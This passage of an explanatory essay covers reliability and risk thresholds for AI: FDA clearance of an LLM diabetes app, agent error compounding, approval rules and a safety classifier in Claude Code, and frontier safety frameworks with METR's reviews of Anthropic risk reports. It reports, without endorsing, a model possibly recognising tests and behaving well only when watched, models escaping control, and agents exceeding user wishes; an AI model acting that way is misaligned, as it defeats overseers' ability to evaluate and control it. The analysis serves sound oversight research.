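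Innolitics, which sells this kind of work to device makers, says the trade is better for both companies and the FDA. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Lenz is more skeptical, because the FDA has formally allowed such trades before but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them. She adds that some of the monitoring might require new legal powers.

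The agency is already trying something similar. MedTech Dive reports that a pilot program called TEMPO lets companies collect data from real use while they are exempt from the usual authorization. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

How well monitoring can replace some advance testing depends on how rare and how serious the errors are. Suppose a device has 20,000 conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 1,000. If clinicians review 100 randomly chosen conversations a day, they will take ten days on average to see the first dangerous answer, and by then the device will have given about 200. If the company had started with 200 conversations a day and the same number of reviews, the device would have given about two. As with other staged releases, monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for some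 advance testing only if the company expands slowly and the first error is unlikely to kill anyone, or if the worst possible error is minor, such as a wrong answer about poison ivy.

### UpDoc: the model talks, the protocol doses

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 and that the company announced it on 25 June 2026, describing it as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models.

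In the system described in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, blood glucose targets and dose-adjustment rules. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and can do so by voice or text. The software then computes the next instruction from the clinician's settings. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm determines the dose.

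This arrangement lowers the reliability that the language model needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic tolerates one dangerous instruction per million. A model that chose the dose itself, with nothing to check it, could make a dangerous error at most once in a million instructions. Now suppose the model only records glucose readings. The app repeats each reading to the patient, who catches nine errors in ten. The protocol averages several readings and caps the dose, so that only 1 in 100 of the remaining errors leads to a dangerous instruction. The model may then record a reading wrongly at a rate of up to

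10⁻⁶ / (0.1 × 0.01) = 10⁻³,

or once in 1,000. The company could demonstrate that with about 3,000 error-free readings instead of 3 million. The protocol does the same job as the conventional safeguards that engineers put around AI in a factory.

The main danger is now that the model passes on the wrong facts, as Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out. If a patient mentions feeling shaky and sweaty, which can be signs of low blood sugar, and the model doesn't record it, the protocol may raise the dose when it should lower it. A cap on the dose might not prevent harm. Asking the patient to confirm might not either, because low blood sugar can cause confusion. The model therefore needs a stricter limit for missed symptoms than for misheard numbers.

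The public record does not show how often either happens. In its summary, the FDA marks clinical studies as "Not applicable" and describes tests of whether people could use the app safely, but it gives no error rate for the conversation. The FDA lets the company update the app without a new application only if the dosing logic stays deterministic, so the company could not use this route to let the language model choose doses.

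### Whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device

The Congressional Research Service wrote on 10 June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI. UpDoc's announcement came 15 days later, so the Service's researchers may not have known about the language model. Timing cannot fully explain the discrepancy, though, because a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, for an article published after the discussion paper came out in August, that the FDA had still not authorized any such device.

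The FDA and the company are most likely classifying different things. The FDA cleared UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator equivalent to an older product, and its summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. The FDA would be classifying the regulated function, a calculator with fixed rules, while the company would be classifying a product that patients talk to through a language model. The June announcement may instead have concerned a later version, which Innolitics could not rule out at the time. Either way, UpDoc is not a precedent for letting a language model choose a treatment.

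### Why long tasks need very reliable steps

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, filling in forms and sending messages. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the task, the agent completes an *n*-step task with probability *r*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
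| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would fail most 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of them, it would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right, or make about one error in 10,000 steps.

Real errors are rarely independent, and when they cluster in a few tasks, more of the other tasks can succeed. If an agent makes all its mistakes on 1 task in 100, for instance because it cannot use one website, it could get 99% of steps right and still complete 99% of tasks. A company that knows only the error rate per step cannot tell how many tasks the agent completes, so it has to measure that directly.

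Checking changes the result even more. Suppose an agent with 99% reliability per step checks its work after every step, catches 90% of its errors and repeats the step when it finds one. Its effective error rate falls to about 0.1% per step, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If it caught 99% of its errors, it would complete 99% of the tasks.

A check at the end can also work. Suppose the agent that succeeds 37% of the time writes software, and automatic tests reject 95% of its faulty programs and none of its good ones. If it starts again after each rejection, about 92% of the programs that pass will be correct. This assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, and that a failed attempt does no damage, which is true of a discarded draft but not of a payment.

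*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, proposes 12 measures to use alongside the share of tasks completed. They cover whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes, fails predictably and avoids severe errors. The researchers tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models may do better, but the distinction between capability and reliability remains useful. An agent that completes 80% of tasks may always fail at the same 20%, and a deployer can then avoid giving it those tasks. If it instead fails at any task one time in five, trying again will often help.

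METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

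A 50% success rate is far below any reliability requirement discussed so far. METR has also published much shorter horizons for 80% success, which still means failing one task in five. In late 2025 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, about a tenth of the length. For some earlier models the ratio was closer to a fifth. If today's best models fall in the same range, which is a guess, their horizon of 27 hours at 50% would mean roughly three to five hours at 80%.

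A deployer that needs a 99% success rate cannot tell from these figures whether an agent meets it. It would have to see the agent complete at least 299 tasks of the relevant length without a failure. The 50% figure is still informative for work that someone can easily check and discard, which includes a lot of programming.

### Limits by reversibility

Many deployers require approval only for agent actions that nobody can undo. This follows from Chow's rule for referring cases to a person. If approval costs $1 and restoring a file from a recycle bin costs $5, asking first is worthwhile only if the agent is wrong more than 20% of the time. For permanently deleting a file worth $5,000, the threshold is 0.02%.

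OpenAI applied a version of this rule to Operator, an agent it released in January 2025 that used a web browser on people's behalf. OpenAI trained it to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and to decline some tasks, such as bank transactions. Operator's system card, the safety report published with it, describes a trial of 100 tasks without these protections, in which the agent made 13 harmful errors. Eight were easy to reverse, but the others included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder for the wrong date.

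With the protections in place, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. Suppose five tasks in 100 would otherwise end in a serious error, and Operator asks before 92% of those too. If users notice every mistake when asked to confirm, serious errors fall to 0.4 per 100 tasks. If they notice only half, serious errors fall to 2.7. In this example, how many mistakes users notice matters more than raising the confirmation rate by the last few percentage points.

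*Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approved 93% of permission requests, so they may not be paying much attention. Anthropic introduced a mode with fewer interruptions, in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking, because programmers can review and undo such edits. A second model checks riskier actions, such as commands that affect other systems, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 8% and 30%.

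That may be acceptable for a programmer with good backups, but not for an agent that orders drugs, where the conventional check on maximum doses described earlier is a better choice. Reversibility also depends on time. A wrong prescription can be reversed until the patient takes the drug, so a hospital that lets an agent prescribe alone needs someone to check its prescriptions before then.

### When uses do not stay separate

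Setting a separate threshold for each use works only if the deployer can tell which use is occurring. A conversation may begin with general questions about diabetes and end with a request for tonight's insulin dose. Crowell explains that the FDA is considering judging devices that hold such conversations on whole, realistic conversations.

A provider can also try to detect the change and transfer the question to a stricter service. The public chatbot in the previous section answered 1,000 questions a week about drug doses and got 1% wrong, against a tolerable rate of 0.1%, or one wrong answer a week. Suppose its provider sends dose questions to a service that almost never errs, but the detector misses 1 question in 20. The ordinary chatbot then answers 50 dose questions a week. If it still gets 1% wrong, it makes one error every two weeks, which is within the limit. But the missed questions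 are likely to be the oddly worded ones, and if the chatbot gets 5% of those wrong, it makes two or three errors a week and exceeds the limit. The provider therefore has to measure the error rate on the missed questions.

People also use products for purposes the maker never stated. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used one for mental health, and notes that commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's authority. Companies have a reason to keep their products outside it, and Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted in the same article, says most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A threshold tied to the stated purpose would miss much of this use. Providers can see what people ask, so they could base their grading on samples of real conversations instead.

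Responsibility is harder to settle because one company usually makes the model and another chooses its use. Under the FDA's approach, the device maker would have to prove that the finished product is safe, even if the maker knows little about the model inside. Model developers could help by voluntarily giving the agency confidential information about a model's training, known failures and planned updates. Hall Render stresses that submitting this information would not authorize the model for any medical use. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations.

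It makes sense to hold the company that chooses the use responsible for the threshold, since it knows what an error would do. But the company cannot keep a promise about reliability if the model changes without warning. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, and how manufacturers, clinicians and hospitals should divide the monitoring, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

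Contracts can close part of the gap. A device maker can insist on a fixed version of the model, advance notice of updates and enough time to repeat its tests. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get those terms from a large model developer, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" information about their models. If the developer refuses, the device maker can choose another model or, like UpDoc, use the model for a task in which its errors do less harm.

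## Limits on catastrophic risk from the most capable models

The developer of a highly capable general-purpose model has less control over how people use it than the maker of a medical app does. Such a developer most fears that terrorists will use the model to make a biological weapon, or that the model will pursue its own aims and escape human control. No AI system has yet caused a disaster of this kind, so developers have no accident record on which to base a limit.

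Catastrophic risks also have no error rate to measure. If a model gives a terrorist accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus, the answer would count as correct on a test of factual knowledge. A model with aims of its own might pass every test because it recognizes when someone is testing it. In March, METR (2026) raised this as its main objection to Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. If the model had noticed the tests, its good behavior in them was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

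Developers and regulators set limits on the estimated risk of a disaster, or on what a model can do before it needs stronger safeguards.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organization will accept. A capability threshold is an ability that triggers additional safeguards once a model has it.

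| | Risk threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Releasing the model may add at most 1 in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people | The model can guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon |
| How a company checks it | By estimating how often people would try, how often they would succeed and how many would die | By testing the model |
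| Main weakness | The estimates are unreliable | The ability is only a rough guide to the harm |

The danger posed by a model's ability depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. A company that considers only abilities may therefore accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without realizing it. It can avoid this by setting risk thresholds that measure both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths.

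Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push risk above that level, and base most of its decisions on tests for those abilities. The fuel depot's engineers worked in the same order when they derived a permitted failure rate from a tolerable accident rate. But the engineers could estimate how often deliveries go wrong, whereas an AI company has to guess how many terrorists will ask for help.

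Regulators also use a third measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Computation is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models need a closer look.

### From a tolerable probability to each safeguard

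Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in a million chance per year that its model enables an attack that kills 1,000 people. It guesses that ten groups a year will seriously try to use the model for such an attack, and that each would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with the model's full help and no chance without it. With no safeguards, the model would lead to an average of 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century.

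The company has a filter that blocks dangerous answers and a team that looks for suspicious accounts and closes them. Together, they may miss at most

10⁻⁶ / (10 × 10⁻³) = 10⁻⁴

of the attempts, or 1 in 10,000. If they fail independently, each may miss 1 attempt in 100. The company could test whether its filter is that good, although hired testers may be less inventive or less patient than real attackers.

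Now suppose that each of the two guesses could be ten times too high or ten times too low.

| | Low guesses | Middle guesses | High guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of success with the model's help | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Attacks per year without safeguards | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Share of attempts both safeguards may miss | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
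| Share each may miss | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

A filter that misses 1 attempt in 100 is ten times better than necessary under the low guesses and ten times too weak under the high ones. More testing of the filter would not show which guesses are right, because the uncertainty is about how many people want to build such weapons and how much a model would help them. The company could rule out the high guesses for a model that has been widely available for years, because they imply an attack every year and somebody would have noticed, but it could not rule them out for a new model with greater abilities.

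The tolerable level is just as uncertain. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries, where the accepted yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹. Under the middle guesses, if the company adopted the strictest industry's limit, each safeguard could miss only about 1 attempt in 32,000.

A company also has to decide which disasters a limit covers. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, poisonous gas and blast, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million. If an AI company allows a risk of 1 in a million for each of four kinds of disaster, it accepts 4 in a million altogether, and five such companies would accept 20 in a million.

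Safeguards can also stop working. If the filter is off for one month a year and misses 1 attempt in 100 the rest of the time, it misses about 9% of attempts over the year. Under the middle guesses, the yearly risk is then more than nine times the limit. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

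### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, separate from the duties for its high-risk tier. Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. The code requires each company to write a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks.

Under the code, a provider divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers based mainly on what models can do. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities, so that the provider plans ahead. The provider then sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may go ahead with a model only if the model's risks meet them. The provider must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may express the estimate in words.

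California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The table gives the New York definition that the legislature passed in June 2025. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature on amendments that largely replace this definition with California's.

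| | Harm covered | Wording on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Systemic risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | "Acceptable", by the provider's own criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
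| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable risk" |

None of the three sets a maximum probability of harm. The figures of 50 and 100 people define how bad a harm has to be before the law covers it. A company still has to decide for itself whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a harm is "material".

California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, but it is legally unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The penalty could also discourage companies from making precise commitments, because a prosecutor can check a promise to keep a risk below 1 in a million more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards.

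### What companies commit to

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organization SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded the passages and reasoning behind each score.

| | Median company | Best score on each criterion combined |
|---|---|---|
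| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. It expects companies to define their risk tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, and every company scored below 25% on this criterion. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development.

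The overall scores are open to dispute. SaferAI took its criteria from a risk management scheme that some of its own staff had proposed, and a company with a good document may not follow it in practice. Companies in a young field will also look weak compared with an industry that has investigated accidents for decades. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable, because anyone can check whether a framework states an acceptable probability.

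The scores apply to the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and some companies have since changed theirs. Anthropic has moved to version 3 of its policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin says this version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also says a separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

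Flexibility has some value when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it undermines much of the purpose of a threshold, which is to commit a company before it knows how much money the decision will cost. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that had weakened without a clear explanation, and they recommend that companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them.

### Whether outsiders can check a "low" risk

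Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals partly with misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developers did not intend. The report states its conclusions in words, calling it "very unlikely" that there is severe misalignment that affects a model's behavior generally and that nobody has noticed. If there is, the report considers the company "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

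Readers can interpret these words very differently. If "very unlikely" means 5% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, there is a 2% chance of a hidden fault that the company would fail to contain. If the words mean 1% and 80%, the chance is 0.2%. The overall misalignment rating had risen from "very low" in the previous report to "low", and that change is hard to interpret for the same reason.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement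 with the rating is less reassuring because it depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and models are becoming more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that appeared only in that version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

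Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all its evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could lead to dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the earlier pace of progress as a warning sign.

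*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. In the public report, Anthropic said the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

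Nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 is poor evidence that the company was below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A company that waits for clear proof of a crossing will probably act too late, but it could avoid this by acting whenever its range of plausible estimates includes the threshold.

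Outsiders still cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and tell readers what kinds of evidence were missing. The public therefore has to trust METR, much as patients trust the FDA's reading of a company's confidential data. Unlike the FDA, which can keep a device off the market, METR can only publish its disagreement.

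Published disagreement may still have some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for the risk from automated research. By August the company had raised its rating to "low".

### Risk compared with what

Many people would try to build weapons or break into computers even if AI did not exist. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that, for existing dangers, a threshold should usually limit marginal risk, the harm a model adds to some baseline. They would state the increase in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For a new danger, such as a model escaping human control, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

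Supporters of a marginal-risk standard argue that a company should be responsible only for the risk its own decision adds. They reason that withholding a model protects nobody if a rival's freely available model already gives the same dangerous help. OpenAI adopted a version of this argument in April 2025. Its framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully.

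Critics object that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose every new model is allowed to add up to 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, compared with the models already available. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000 higher, and no company has broken the limit. The FDA's practice of comparing each device with its predecessor could let risk build up in a similar way.

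If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk because attackers could have used the other, even though the two releases together added all of the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could even measure its added risk against models it expects competitors to release, so that each company behaves recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors.

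Fixing the baseline at a particular date would prevent the drift. A regulator could, for example, compare the risk from each new model with the risk before any model had the ability in question, and divide a total allowance of added risk among the companies. But if careless rivals had used up the allowance, a careful company might have to withhold a model that adds no further risk.

Marginal risk is a sensible measure of what one company's decision will change, but a poor limit for protecting the public, who face the total risk. No company can enforce a limit on total risk because it does not control its rivals. That is a good reason for governments to set the limit, and Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

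### Whether invented probabilities are worse than none

Nobody has good data on how often AI will help someone commit mass murder, so any estimate of the probability is largely a matter of judgement. Koessler and colleagues call this the key argument against risk thresholds. They add that if a company needs a low number to release its product, it can adjust uncertain estimates until it gets one, and the result will look more scientific than it is.

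The American space shuttle shows how relying on a wrong risk estimate can be worse than having none. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The program lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

Breaking a disaster into steps may make estimates easier to check. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about each stage of a biological attack, such as having the idea, acquiring the organism and releasing it, so that nobody can easily steer the final result. But errors in the estimates for each step multiply. If experts give each of five steps a 10% chance, their combined estimate for a successful attack is 1 in 100,000, but if the true chance of each step is 30%, the result is about 1 in 400. The steps are also unlikely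 to be independent, because a group skilled enough to grow a virus is more likely to manage the next step.

Describing a risk in words does not avoid the problem, however. In 1951, a group of CIA analysts agreed to describe a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, one of the agency's senior analysts, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A company's board could likewise approve a "low" risk while its members disagree about how likely the harm is.

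A company that releases a model accepts some probability of disaster, even if it never states that probability. Stating it lets outsiders compare the company's tolerance with the limits for chemical plants and aircraft, and see which assumption most affects the estimate. In the earlier calculation, for example, the company would learn more from better evidence on how much its model helps a would-be attacker than from a more precise measurement of the filter's miss rate.

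Koessler and colleagues conclude that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. That seems right, provided that companies publish a range, the assumptions behind it and where the estimators disagreed. At NASA, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. That range would have been useless for deciding whether a launch was safe enough, but a good reason to find out why the engineers were so much more worried.
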